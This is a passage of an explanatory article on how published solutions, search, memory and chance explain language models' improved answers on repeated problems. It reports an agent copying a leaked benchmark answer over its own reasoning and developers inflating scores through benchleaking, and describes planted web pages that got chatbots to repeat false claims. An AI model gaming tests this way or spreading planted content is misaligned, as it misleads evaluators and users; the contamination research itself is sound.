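# Testing language models on the same problem over time: do published solutions explain better answers?

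## What is being tested when a model gets the same problem again?

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A common way to check whether they are improving is to go back to a problem that one of them got wrong and ask again. Suppose a model fails a logic puzzle in March. In April somebody posts a worked solution on a public web page, and in June the model gets the puzzle right. Perhaps it has become better at reasoning, or perhaps it had the solution. Those are the obvious readings, but at least six things could have produced the right answer in June:

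- Nothing changed, and the model happened to fail in March and succeed in June, as a coin may land tails and then heads.
- The company changed the service around the model, for instance by giving it more time to work before it answers.
- The company swapped in a model that reasons better.
- The company swapped in a model that had learned the posted solution in training.
- The model searched the web while it was answering and found the solution.
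- The chatbot carried something over from an earlier chat, such as the one in March in which the user explained where it went wrong.

Several of these can be true together. A public solution is a correct answer or worked solution that anyone can read on the web from a known date. Leakage, which many papers call "contamination", is any way a public solution helps a model answer the same problem. Training-time leakage happens when the solution was in the model's training data, and search-time leakage happens when the model finds it on the web while answering. Memory of earlier chats counts as leakage only when the remembered material came from the public solution, for example because the user pasted it into one of those chats.

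### What can change between March and June

Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts a huge body of text well. Using the finished model does not change its weights. A snapshot is a dated version of a model whose weights are meant to stay fixed, so a February snapshot's training cannot have included a solution that first appeared in April.

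A newer snapshot might have seen the published solution in training, depending on its training cutoff, the date after which, by the developer's account, no text is in the training data. The cutoff can fall well before the release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, but gives January 2026 as the end of its training data. If that is right, someone who tried the puzzle on this model in June can rule out training-time leakage, even though the model came out two months after the solution. Anthropic also gives an earlier "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the training data ends in July 2025 and the reliable knowledge cutoff is January 2025. The later date matters for leakage, since the data could still include a single web page from the final months, which are less well covered.

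Most people use a hosted service, meaning a model reached through a company's website or interface, rather than a bare snapshot. The company can change this service without notice. Even a customer who asks for a particular snapshot gets it through such a service. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises fixed weights for each model name, but warns that the surrounding software can change, including the router that directs requests, the safety filters and the code that picks the words. Updates to these occasionally cause small differences in behavior.

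New facts can also reach a model through its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company puts in front of every chat. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces a notice to Claude about a suspension of access to two Claude models in June 2026, after the training cutoff. With that notice, the model could answer questions about the suspension without new weights or a search. A company could supply the answer to a logic puzzle in the same way, though this is unlikely.

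Earlier chats can also affect a chatbot's answer when it gets the same problem again. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the chatbot can draw on past chats, saved notes and files, and can use what it has stored to word a web search. OpenAI may also use personal chats to improve its models unless the user turns that setting off, so a tester who explains the right answer may be supplying training data. Starting a new chat does not prevent this. Even a "temporary" chat can use existing memories unless the user picks "Unpersonalized" before sending the first message, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*.

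### Why one right answer says little

All of that concerns things that might have changed. The dullest explanation on the list, chance, needs no change at all.

A model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. A different token early in the answer can lead to a different argument. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) describe each answer as one random draw from a probability distribution over possible answers, which is fixed by the snapshot, the settings and the prompt together. A tester wants to know the probability of a correct answer, but asking once shows only whether that one answer was correct.

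Suppose the model has a 30% chance of solving the puzzle in both March and June. The chance that it fails in March and succeeds in June is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%. This understates the problem, because people retest the puzzles that the model failed, and the chance of success in June given a failure in March is 30%. Someone who retests 20 such failures in June should expect the model to solve about six, even if it hasn't improved. They won't see any puzzles that the model solved in March but would fail in June, because they retested only the failures.

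Current models fairly often fall in this middle ground, where they are neither reliably right nor reliably wrong. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test of reading land changes from satellite images, asked each model the same 226 questions three times. The six leading models each had between 11 and 28 questions that they got right on some tries and wrong on others, while a weaker model, GPT-6 Luna, had 100. Models are also inconsistent on very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models questions that people find simple. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

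Chance can even produce what looks like a trend. *When Elo Lies* (2026) reports three runs of several models on the same programming contest problems, scored on the contest site's rating scale for people. DeepSeek v3.1 rose with each run, from 1365 to 1580, which would have looked like steady progress if the runs had been a month apart. MiniMax-M2 fell by 349 points.

Most models have a setting called temperature. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, but answers can still vary between runs. Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, ran each of their setups 30 times and found about as much spread between runs at temperature zero as at 0.7. One reason, according to an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab that Willison (2025) quotes, is that a server handles many people's requests together in batches. The size of the batch depends on how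 busy the server is, and it slightly alters the arithmetic, which can change the probabilities enough to tip a close choice between two tokens.

The remedy is to ask many times, but the estimate improves slowly. If a model solves a puzzle half the time, the standard error of its estimated success rate is still about 16 percentage points after ten tries and 5 points after a hundred.

### The leakage effect

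With probabilities in place of single answers, it is possible to say exactly what the published solution contributed. Let p₁(t) be the probability of a correct answer on date t, in the world as it is. Let p₀(t) be what that probability would have been on the same date had the solution never been published. The leakage effect is the difference:

L(t) = p₁(t) − p₀(t)

Both terms refer to the same date, and this is the whole point of the definition. The comparison that people naturally make is between June and March, and it mixes two things:

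p₁(June) − p(March) = L(June) + [p₀(June) − p(March)]

Suppose a model solved the puzzle 20% of the time in March and solves it 70% of the time in June. If it would have reached 50% by June without leakage, then leakage accounts for 20 points of the gain. The other 30 come from whatever else changed, such as a better model, a longer thinking time, or a memory of the user's own corrections.

The idea has precedent in research on how models memorize text. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines memorization of an example as a model's expected performance on it when the example is in the training data, minus the expected performance when it is not. *TRAP* (2026) points out that this subtraction cancels everything a model could learn about the example from the rest of its data, leaving only the effect of the example itself. The leakage effect is the same difference,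 extended to include what the model can find through search.

Nobody observes p₀, because the solution did go up in April and no company trains a second copy of its model on a web without that page. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) addresses the same problem with training data by estimating average effects over many examples, because the missing term is so hard to estimate for any single one. The same probably holds for puzzles, so a claim about a single famous puzzle is much harder to support than a claim about two hundred obscure ones.

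The effect L may be small. *AICrypto* (2025) tested models on 150 hacking challenges, 85 of which had official solutions online. The models did no better on those 85, and tended to do worse. This comparison doesn't measure L, because the two groups contain different challenges and the ones with published solutions may be harder. But it is a reason not to assume that a model has benefited from a published solution just because one exists.

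The definition also removes only the solution from the imagined world, not the puzzle. Once a puzzle embarrasses developers, as the question of whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash did, a developer may train a model on hundreds of similar puzzles without using the posted answer. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this practice "benchmaxxing" and distinguishes it from "benchleaking", in which the test items themselves enter the training data. By the definition above, a gain from benchmaxxing is not leakage if the developer would have done the same training without the published solution. Such a gain may still reflect little improvement in general ability.

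### Three ways of asking again

A fixed problem is one that testers give a model repeatedly, with the same wording and scoring. "Asking again" can mean three different experiments, and reports that a model has finally solved a puzzle are not always clear about which one the testers ran.

One way to repeat the test is to give the problem to the same snapshot of the model. The weights are the same, so an improvement can't come from a better model or from the solution leaking into training between tests. It could still come from chance, from changes in the service around the weights, or from search or memory if the tester left them on. With search and memory off, the model ordinarily can't see the posted solution, so the test shows how much answers vary by themselves, which can be quite a lot. Tschisgale and Wulff gave one snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics task ten times every three hours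 for about three months. They found no upward or downward trend, but the average score varied with the hour and the day of the week.

Another way is to ask the same product again after updates, as someone does by typing the puzzle into ChatGPT in March and again in June. All six explanations remain possible in this case. A change over time in a hosted service's answers to the same questions is called drift, whatever its cause, and the answers can get better or worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that GPT-4 became much worse at recognizing prime numbers between March and June 2023.

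A product can keep its name while the model or its settings change. From March through May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company released GPT-5.4 Thinking, updated its faster "Instant" models several times and retired GPT-5.1. Chats begun with GPT-5.1 continued automatically on a newer model, so a user who reopened the March conversation would have been talking to a different model. Sometimes only a setting changes, as in January 2026, when OpenAI accidentally shortened the "Extended" thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking. It restored the old level on February 4, so a model that failed a puzzle on February 1 and solved it on February 5 might have succeeded because it had more time to think.

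The remaining design gives one problem to successive models, each a known snapshot. This is the natural way to measure progress, and it removes the uncertainty about which model answered. On its own, it cannot separate the effect of a better model from that of training-time leakage, because the newer model usually has both better training and a later cutoff. Search needs to be off, and differences between models can still arise by chance. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) found two gaps between older and newer versions of Claude models, and only one held up in fresh runs.

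Testers can avoid leakage by keeping the solution private. For *First Proof* (2026), a team of mathematicians tried about 20 research-level questions on Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 Pro, and then on GPT-5.2 Pro when it came out a few weeks later. They kept their answers encrypted and switched off the sharing of their chats for training, though Google still held the chats for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. With no public solution, p₁ and p₀ are equal and the leakage effect is zero, so such a test cannot measure what effect publication would have had.

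### Why the cause matters

People give a model the puzzle mainly to learn how it will do on problems that nobody has solved for it. Better reasoning also helps with those problems, while leakage mostly improves the answer to the one puzzle, although a good worked solution might teach the model a method that helps with a few similar problems.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* measured how much models' scores fell when 89 programming tasks were modified by changing the requirements or the starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash dropped from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the modified tasks are harder, and the paper presents it as a sign of benchmaxxing more than of leaked answers.

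Its evidence on a model called ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base is more direct. When given one problem from HumanEval, a well-known set of programming exercises, the model answered it and then wrote out the next problems in the set with their official solutions. In one case it also reproduced a typing error from the original. Over repeated probes it reproduced 96% of the set in this way. Its average score across 20 tests was 85.2, the highest of four models. When the researchers marked every reproduced item as wrong, its average fell to 68.6, the lowest of the four. This correction is harsh, since the model could surely have solved some of those items unaided. Still, the model with the highest original average was also the one whose score depended most on answers it had already seen.

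## How does a published solution get into a model, and how long does it take?

Before a worked solution to the logic puzzle can influence a released model's weights, a developer has to collect the page it appears on, keep the page through several rounds of filtering, train a model on it and release that model. The page can drop out at any of these steps.

### From a web page to the weights

Developers gather web text with crawlers, programs that follow links and save the pages they reach. OpenAI's crawler is GPTBot, according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and Anthropic's is ClaudeBot, according to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Both companies say their crawlers follow robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists the parts of the site that crawlers should not visit, and don't bypass passwords or paywalls.

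Both also train on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI applies site owners' opt-outs to such archives where it can. But Common Crawl ignores paywalls, according to a report in *The Atlantic* cited in *Enforcement day is here!* (2026) by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group that grades these disclosures. Opt-outs also don't prevent a reader from copying the solution into a forum post.

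Developers then filter the text. OpenAI lists filters for quality and safety, and deduplication, which means removing repeated text. Deduplication may reduce a solution that fifty sites have reposted word for word to one copy or a few, and the number of copies affects how much a model memorizes. Developers may also remove well-known test sets, but their list is unlikely to include a puzzle from somebody's blog.

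The surviving text goes into pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. The developers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 each report more than 10 trillion tokens of training text. The developer then trains the model further on selected material, in a stage called post-training. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists example instructions, human preferences and data for reinforcement learning among the post-training material for Gemini 3 Pro. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and the developer's software rewards good answers. A puzzle can enter at this stage with only its final answer. The developer then tests and releases the model.

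### How many weeks or months

European Union law requires developers to publish these training summaries, so the dates for recent models are fairly reliable. The table also uses OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), the specifications in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* and, for GPT-5, a third-party list, *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026). The gap is the time from the latest date given for any of a model's data to the model's release.

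| Model | Web data or stated cutoff | Latest data of any kind | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 30, 2024 | not given | August 7, 2025 | about 10 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | not given | November 2025 | about 10 months |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | February 2026 | April 23, 2026 | about 2 months |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | July 2026 | July 23, 2026 | about 3 weeks at most |
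| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | not given | September 1, 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | about May 2026 | August 6, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | 4 weeks |

The summaries don't divide the gap into training, testing and release. They also leave out the wait before a crawler reaches the page, which could be long for an obscure blog. Most solutions would therefore take longer than the gap to get into a model.

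The crawl for GPT-6 Astra ended about three months before release, but some other data is as recent as August. That data may be chats or specially written exercises, since the summary lists both as sources. A solution posted in June would have missed the crawl but could still have reached the model some other way.

The cutoff that a developer advertises can be earlier than either date. OpenAI's page for programmers, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a cutoff of April 30, 2026. Anthropic's model comparison gives Claude Opus 5 a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, but according to its training summary, the crawler collected pages until July. Someone who published a solution in June and relied on the May date could wrongly rule out training-time leakage. The safe date to use is the latest one in any of the documents.

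Even that date is vague, because developers write that they collected "some data" up to it without saying how much or what kind, as the AI Accountability Lab complains. They name Common Crawl but not the version, and none lists the websites it crawled, so a tester can't look up whether the page with the solution was in the data.

A summary can also be out of date. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that trains a released model further should update its summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Google uses one summary for a whole family, from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, and says in it that it may update models after the January 2025 cutoff.

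A recent release doesn't guarantee recent training data either. According to Anthropic (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 came out in September 2026 and Haiku 5.5 in October. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 as the cutoff for all three, and Anthropic lists the same month for the newer Fable 5.2. If those cutoffs cover all the training data, which the case of Opus 5 gives some reason to doubt, none of the four models was trained on a solution posted in July 2026.

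### Why two days are not enough

Suppose someone gives a model snapshot the puzzle on Monday, posts the solution on Tuesday and asks again on Wednesday. The snapshot's weights haven't changed, so with search and memory off, a better answer on Wednesday comes from chance or a change in the surrounding software.

Explaining the answer to the model doesn't alter the weights either. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge* describes a man who asked ChatGPT how to drink from a cup with a sealed top and an open bottom. The cup was upside down. ChatGPT didn't work that out even from a photo, and when he finally turned the cup over on camera, it concluded that the cup must be reversible. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, explains there that a model learns only when its developer puts it through a training cycle, and that a single correction would then compete with many millions of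 other pieces of data. (She also says that the car wash puzzle has "been learned".)

A hosted service can change overnight, but only if its operator changes it. On May 5, 2026, OpenAI announced a new default model for all ChatGPT users (*GPT‑5.5 Instant*, 2026). A user who asked the puzzle on May 4 and again a few days later may well have reached two different models. But the new model is very unlikely to have learned a solution posted on May 4. If it shares GPT-5.5's training data, as its name suggests, its newest data was from February.

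Programmers can run into the same swap without noticing, because some model names are pointers that can be redirected to a different model. Neowin reports that programmers could reach the new default model as "chat-latest", a name that doesn't identify a particular snapshot. For older Claude models, Anthropic offers short names such as "claude-sonnet-4-5" that point to the most recent dated snapshot. From the 4.6 generation on, short names such as "claude-sonnet-4-6" look the same, but each refers to a fixed snapshot.

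Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a much faster cycle. To retrain its Composer model, it collects billions of tokens of users' interactions with the current version, turns them into reward signals, adjusts the weights, runs its tests and deploys the result. This takes about five hours, so the model can change several times a day. For a separate model called Tab, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a version and collect the data for the next training step.

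Cursor's model weights could therefore change between Monday and Wednesday, but a solution posted on the web probably wouldn't reach them that quickly. According to Daily Dose of DS, the rewards reflect signals such as whether the user kept a suggested edit or sent a dissatisfied follow-up message. Users would have to bring in the posted solution themselves, and enough of them would have to bring the same problem for it to stand out among billions of tokens.

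### Chats, corrections and collected failures

Cursor is unusually quick to train on what its users type, but other companies do it too. OpenAI lists interactions with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex among the sources for GPT-6 Astra, subject to users' settings, and Google lists chats with its Gemini apps. Anthropic used to train on users' data only if they opted in, but since September 25, 2025, it has done so unless they opt out, as Wheeler reported in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025).

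Turning off the training setting doesn't exclude every chat. In a notice on model training, Anthropic also lists chats that users send as feedback and chats that it has flagged for breaking its usage policy. The thumbs-down button counts as feedback, so a tester who has turned training off can still make a failed puzzle available for training by clicking that button.

In Google's Gemini notebooks, a solution pasted into the chat is more likely to be used for training than the same solution in an attached file. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) notes that Google may use the chats to improve its models, with help from human reviewers, but does not directly train generative models on files that users add as sources.

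One person's correction probably has very little effect, for the reason Danilevsky gives. A famous puzzle is different, because thousands of people may paste the same solution into their chats.

Developers can also look for failures. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant on conversations flagged for factual errors and counted 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims, as Chowdhry reports in *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Instant As New Default Model*. So the company collects failures and tests new models on them, but this figure doesn't show whether it also trains on them.

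According to the GPT-6 Astra summary, OpenAI and its vendors write data to improve the model on many kinds of task. OpenAI also generates synthetic data with earlier models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and with specialized models where training material is scarce. A developer could use any of these methods for benchmaxxing by creating exercises modeled on an embarrassing puzzle, without waiting for a crawler. If the August data for GPT-6 Astra included such exercises, a model trained on them reached the public about four weeks later.

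Synthetic data could also contain the posted solution itself. If the model that writes the exercises can search the web, it may reproduce a solution that the crawl missed. The training summaries aren't detailed enough to show whether this has happened.

### Memory in the user's account

Account memory is much faster because it doesn't change the model's weights. A solution that a user pastes into one chat can be available in another the next day.

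Many users have memory turned on without having chosen it. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Claude's memory is on by default for the Free, Pro and Max plans and off by default for Team and Enterprise organizations. In June 2026, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT's free users answers that draw on a reduced set of their past chats. So two people who repeat the same test on different plans may be testing under different conditions.

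This route is easier to check than training. Claude's users can read, edit and delete the items in memory. According to Neowin, ChatGPT shows some of the saved memories or past chats it used for a personalized answer. If the March conversation appears there, it is a likely explanation for the better answer. Memory could still have contributed if the conversation doesn't appear, because ChatGPT shows only some of the context it used.

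### How many copies does it take?

A page can be included in pretraining data and still not help a model. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on this. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million weights, on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test portion of MATH, a set of competition problems with worked solutions. The test portion contains 5,000 problems and about 1.4 million tokens. Each model then had to write full solutions, and software checked the final answers.

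Models that had seen up to 10 copies scored about the same as models that had seen none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

Even a single copy of the test in the training data affected the models' loss, though not their scores. Loss is low when a model predicts a text well. The researchers estimated the lowest loss on the test solutions that a model trained on clean data could reach with unlimited computing power. Almost every model that had trained on the test even once had a loss below that limit. The limit comes from extending a fitted curve to infinity, so its exact value is not very reliable. Still, a model apparently gets better at predicting a solution long before it can reproduce it.

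The effect of a given number of copies depends on the size of the training set and the model, so these results don't show that one blog post is harmless and a hundred are dangerous. The largest model was trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, and 100 copies of an average problem with its solution make up about four in every million of them. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, the same share would take about 145,000 copies. But leading models are far larger than 344 million weights, and larger models memorized more from the same number of copies, so the threshold for leading models is probably well below 145,000. Released models can recite famous problems, as ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did with most of HumanEval, but how many copies that took is unknown.

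Later training can weaken a model's memory of a solution. Schaeffer and colleagues trained some models on up to 16 times the standard amount of text, all of it fresh. Models that had seen few copies of the test solutions got better at predicting them, while models that had seen many copies got worse. The number of copies separating the two groups fell from 32 for the smallest model to one for a model with 93 million weights.

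They also gave models extra training on MATH's practice problems, which are not in the test. This lowered test loss for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies, had no effect at 10, and raised it for models that had seen more. On problems with changed numbers, which the models had never seen, the practice helped in 14 of 17 cases. So the heavily exposed models were learning some mathematics while forgetting the planted solutions, and the forgetting had the larger effect on their test results. In the same way, a newer model could do worse than its predecessor on a leaked problem even though it is better at the subject.

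Scores also depended on sampling temperature. They held steady up to about 0.56. At 1.0, the score of models trained on 1,000 copies fell by a factor of 40, to the level of models trained on none. The scores of models trained on 10 copies or fewer, which were much lower to begin with, fell by only about half.

The reason is that reciting a long solution takes a correct choice at every token. If each choice has a 99% chance of being right, the model gets through 100 tokens 37% of the time and through 400 tokens only 2% of the time. The researchers describe this with a curve for the loss at position t in the solution:

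loss(t) ≈ E + A · t^(−α)

Here E is the part of the loss that never goes away, A sets the size of the rest, and α says how fast the rest shrinks as the model gets further into the text. The chance of reciting all T tokens is roughly e raised to minus the sum of these losses. What happens in a long solution depends on E and α:

- If E is clearly above zero, the chance falls exponentially with length, and long recitations are practically impossible.
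- If E is near zero and α is at most 1, the chance falls more slowly but still heads to zero.
- If E is near zero and α is above 1, each further token becomes so certain that the chance levels off, and the model can keep reciting for as long as the solution lasts.

Raising the temperature has roughly the same effect as dividing α by the temperature, which can move a model out of the last state. In the largest model, after 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1.0 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and reduced it to almost zero at 400 tokens.

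All of this concerns models that had to recite a whole solution. Many viral puzzles have a one-word answer, such as "drive", and a model that has memorized only that word can write its own argument for it. Raising the temperature would probably be much less effective at exposing that kind of memory.

### Paraphrases, translations and near-copies

Even if the original page never reaches the training data, something close to it may. A forum user might retell the solution in other words, somebody might translate it, or a blogger might work through almost the same puzzle with different numbers. This indirect leakage is hard to block because deduplication usually works by matching text, so it can miss retellings even when it catches reposts. Searching the data for the original wording has the same weakness.

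How much such near-copies help is uncertain. Schaeffer and colleagues tested their models on variants of the original problems with only the wording or only the numbers changed. The gains from training on the originals did not carry over to either kind. Models trained on 316 copies of the originals scored no more than 0.04% on the variants, the same as models trained on none.

That result is weaker evidence against indirect leakage than it looks. The models were trained on the original problem and tested on a variant, which is the reverse of indirect leakage. They were also too small to do competition mathematics, so they couldn't adapt a memorized solution. A large model that can already do the algebra may need only the trick, which it could learn from a paraphrase or a similar problem. The experiment didn't cover translations, but current models work across many languages, so a solution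 in Korean might help with a question in English.

### The routes and what blocks them

The delays below are the shortest plausible ones, based on the models and services described above.

| Route | Shortest plausible delay | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| A crawler collects the page and a new model trains on it | About 3 weeks for Claude Opus 5, 2 to 10 months for the other models | Keeping the solution private, or testing a snapshot whose latest data is older than the post |
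| A new model trains on a paraphrase, translation or near-copy | The same, plus the time it takes someone to write it | Testing an older snapshot; deduplication is unreliable |
| The developer writes or generates exercises based on a known failure | About 4 weeks, going by GPT-6 Astra's latest data | Testing an older snapshot, or keeping the failure private |
| The developer trains on chats and feedback | About 5 hours at Cursor, weeks for a new general model | Turning training off, not sending feedback, and never giving the model the solution |
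| Account memory carries the solution into a later chat | The next chat | Turning memory off, or using an account that has never seen the problem |
| The model finds the page by searching | As soon as the search tool can find it | Turning search off |

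## How much do models gain when they can find the solution by search?

Search-time leakage doesn't require retraining, so a model could answer the logic puzzle better within days of the solution being published. The gain depends on whether the model searches, whether it finds the page with the solution, and how much that page improves its answer.

### From the question to a search

Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) traced how chatbots search in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, using 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The model first decides whether to search. If it does, it writes one or more queries, reads the results, often writes further queries based on them, and then combines what it found with its existing knowledge. A posted solution can reach the model through the search results, which usually include a short extract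 from each page, or when the model opens the page.

The model rarely includes the whole puzzle in its search query. Nearly 80% of users' prompts had more than 20 words, while almost all its queries had fewer than 10 to 15. Whether it finds the solution therefore depends partly on the words it picks, which may differ the next time.

A model that can search may not do so. When Amani and colleagues gave the same 1,000 prompts to four models, GPT-5.3-chat used search on 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Part of the difference comes from the standing instructions each company gives its model. OpenAI's o4-mini usually used search on 634 prompts, but on only 478 when given the instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat. That was still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat.

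A logic puzzle usually contains everything needed to solve it, so a model that searches sparingly may answer without searching. But all four chatbots ran searches on a growing share of prompts over time, so the same prompt is more likely to trigger a search in June than in March.

Searching doesn't always help, either. On the prompts where it chose to search, GPT-5.3-chat scored 3.50 out of 5 for factual accuracy with search and 2.81 with search disabled. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lower with search (3.29) than without it (3.41).

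Checking the sources under a chatbot's answer doesn't conclusively show whether it found the solution, because Amani and colleagues found that some claims in the answers came from search results the model had not cited.

### How soon a new page turns up in answers

The cleanest way to measure how quickly search brings new text into a chatbot's answers is to publish a new false claim and wait for a chatbot to repeat it. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, did this in early 2026, as he describes in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. On his personal website, he ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and put himself first. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking to people who asked.

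A Business Insider reporter then tried to take his title with an article about a later contest, but failed. Germain says this was because several other pages had repeated his ranking by then, including his own BBC article, which said the ranking was false.

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, run in April 2026. The researchers posted articles about an invented concept on nine publishing sites and questioned ten AI search services every day. Eight of the ten cited the articles within a week. Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, cited them on the first day after publication, while ChatGPT took three to five days. Separately, the researchers paid a marketing firm $14 to post about an invented imaging technique, and Doubao cited one of the posts within an hour.

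Whether a model can find a page depends greatly on where it is published. Liu and colleagues put 40 posts about one topic on a self-hosted blog, and no service cited any of them within a week. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published 56 pages, each about a different made-up claim. Some went on an established website, some on new sites that the researchers submitted to Google by hand, and some on new sites left for search engines to discover. Google indexed the first two groups within 48 hours, but AI companies' crawlers took ten days to reach the established site.

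On day 25, ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro cited, used or listed the pages in 31% of their answers. The figure was 42% for the first two groups of pages and zero for the pages left to be discovered. Guerra and colleagues didn't question the chatbots during the first ten days, so their results don't show how early the pages could have appeared in answers.

Tangermann reports in Futurism that researchers uploaded two fake studies of an invented skin disease, "bixonimania", in 2024, and that chatbots were describing it as real within weeks. Given how long training takes, the chatbots probably found the studies by search rather than learning about them in training, but the article doesn't establish this.

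A service that has found a page doesn't always use it again. After ChatGPT first cited the concept invented by Liu and colleagues, it cited their articles in 35% of its later answers and repeated an invented detail in 10%. Doubao cited the articles in 86% and repeated a detail in 66%. Perplexity cited the articles in 37% of its answers but repeated none of the details. So a chatbot that fails the puzzle twice after the solution is published online may still find it on the third try.

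Taking the page down doesn't stop the leak right away. Liu and colleagues deleted their articles after 11 days, but Doubao kept citing them until the test ended four days later.

Invented facts are an easy case, because a model can't work them out and has few other pages to read. After the first citation, the services cited the planted articles in 63% of answers about the invented concept, but in only 19% of answers about a topic that people had already discussed widely. A viral puzzle is more like the widely discussed topic, since its solution has to compete with jokes, wrong answers and news stories. Testers should therefore treat search-time leakage as possible from the day after a solution appears, but far from certain that early, especially if the solution is on an obscure blog.

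### Test questions found on Hugging Face

Planted facts show how quickly a page's content can appear in a model's answer, but not how much it helps with a hard problem. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, measured that benefit with questions whose answers were already online. They tested three of Perplexity's search agents, models that search repeatedly before answering, and recorded every page the agents retrieved. Many of the leaked answers came from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and test sets. The official copies of some tests there are restricted, but other users had uploaded open copies with the answers.

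The researchers used three test sets:

- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 very hard questions written by experts. The agents retrieved a Hugging Face copy for about 3.4% of them.
- SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, and the share was between 1.0% and 1.2%.
- GPQA has graduate-level science questions. Each agent answered the whole set four times, and the share was between 1.9% and 4.2%.

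The paper's summary gives a figure of about 3% for all three, but this fits only HLE well. The detection method was also crude. It flagged any page whose address contained "huggingface" and the short name of the test, such as "hle". It would therefore flag a Hugging Face page with "athletes" in its address and miss a copy on any other site. Still, the agents' reasoning leaves little doubt that some of the leaks were real. In one case, Sonar Deep Research worked out an answer, found a different one in a copy of HLE and gave that one instead.

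On HLE, Sonar Pro scored over 10 percentage points higher on the leaked questions than on the others, and Sonar Deep Research about 20 points higher. The leaked questions may have been easier, so Han and colleagues repeated them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15%. A difference in difficulty can't explain this fall, because the questions were the same both times.

When the researchers blocked the site, Sonar Deep Research's accuracy on its leaked GPQA questions fell, even though the simpler comparison had shown no benefit from leaks on GPQA. In that comparison, the agents did no better on leaked questions than on the others, and sometimes did worse. Most likely, the leaked questions were harder for Sonar Deep Research to begin with, and the leak had made up for this.

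Blocking a site is an imperfect test, though. If the agent finds another copy of the solution elsewhere, the drop in performance understates the leakage. The agent also loses any legitimate help the site offered, which makes the drop larger.

In another experiment, Han and colleagues restricted the agents to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search but well above those with no search. Comparing the unrestricted and restricted scores comes close to comparing p₁ with p₀, the chances of a correct answer with and without publication, because the restriction removes everything people posted about the questions after seeing them. But it also removes all other new information, and it depends on the dates recorded for web pages, which are sometimes missing.

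All of these results come from Perplexity's agents in mid-2025. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link at the time, possibly because their tools couldn't read the site's data previews. A later test of Google's agent shows that this gave no lasting protection against leaks from the wider web.

### When the page shows the answer

Retrieving a copy of a test is not the same as seeing the answer, since the page may list only the questions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, therefore distinguished three grades of leakage:

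- Metadata leakage means that a search result's address points to a test set or an exam-preparation site. The researchers detected it by matching addresses against a list of patterns.
- Question leakage means that a page contains the question or its source passage, but not the answer. They detected it by finding the longest stretch of text that the page and the question shared.
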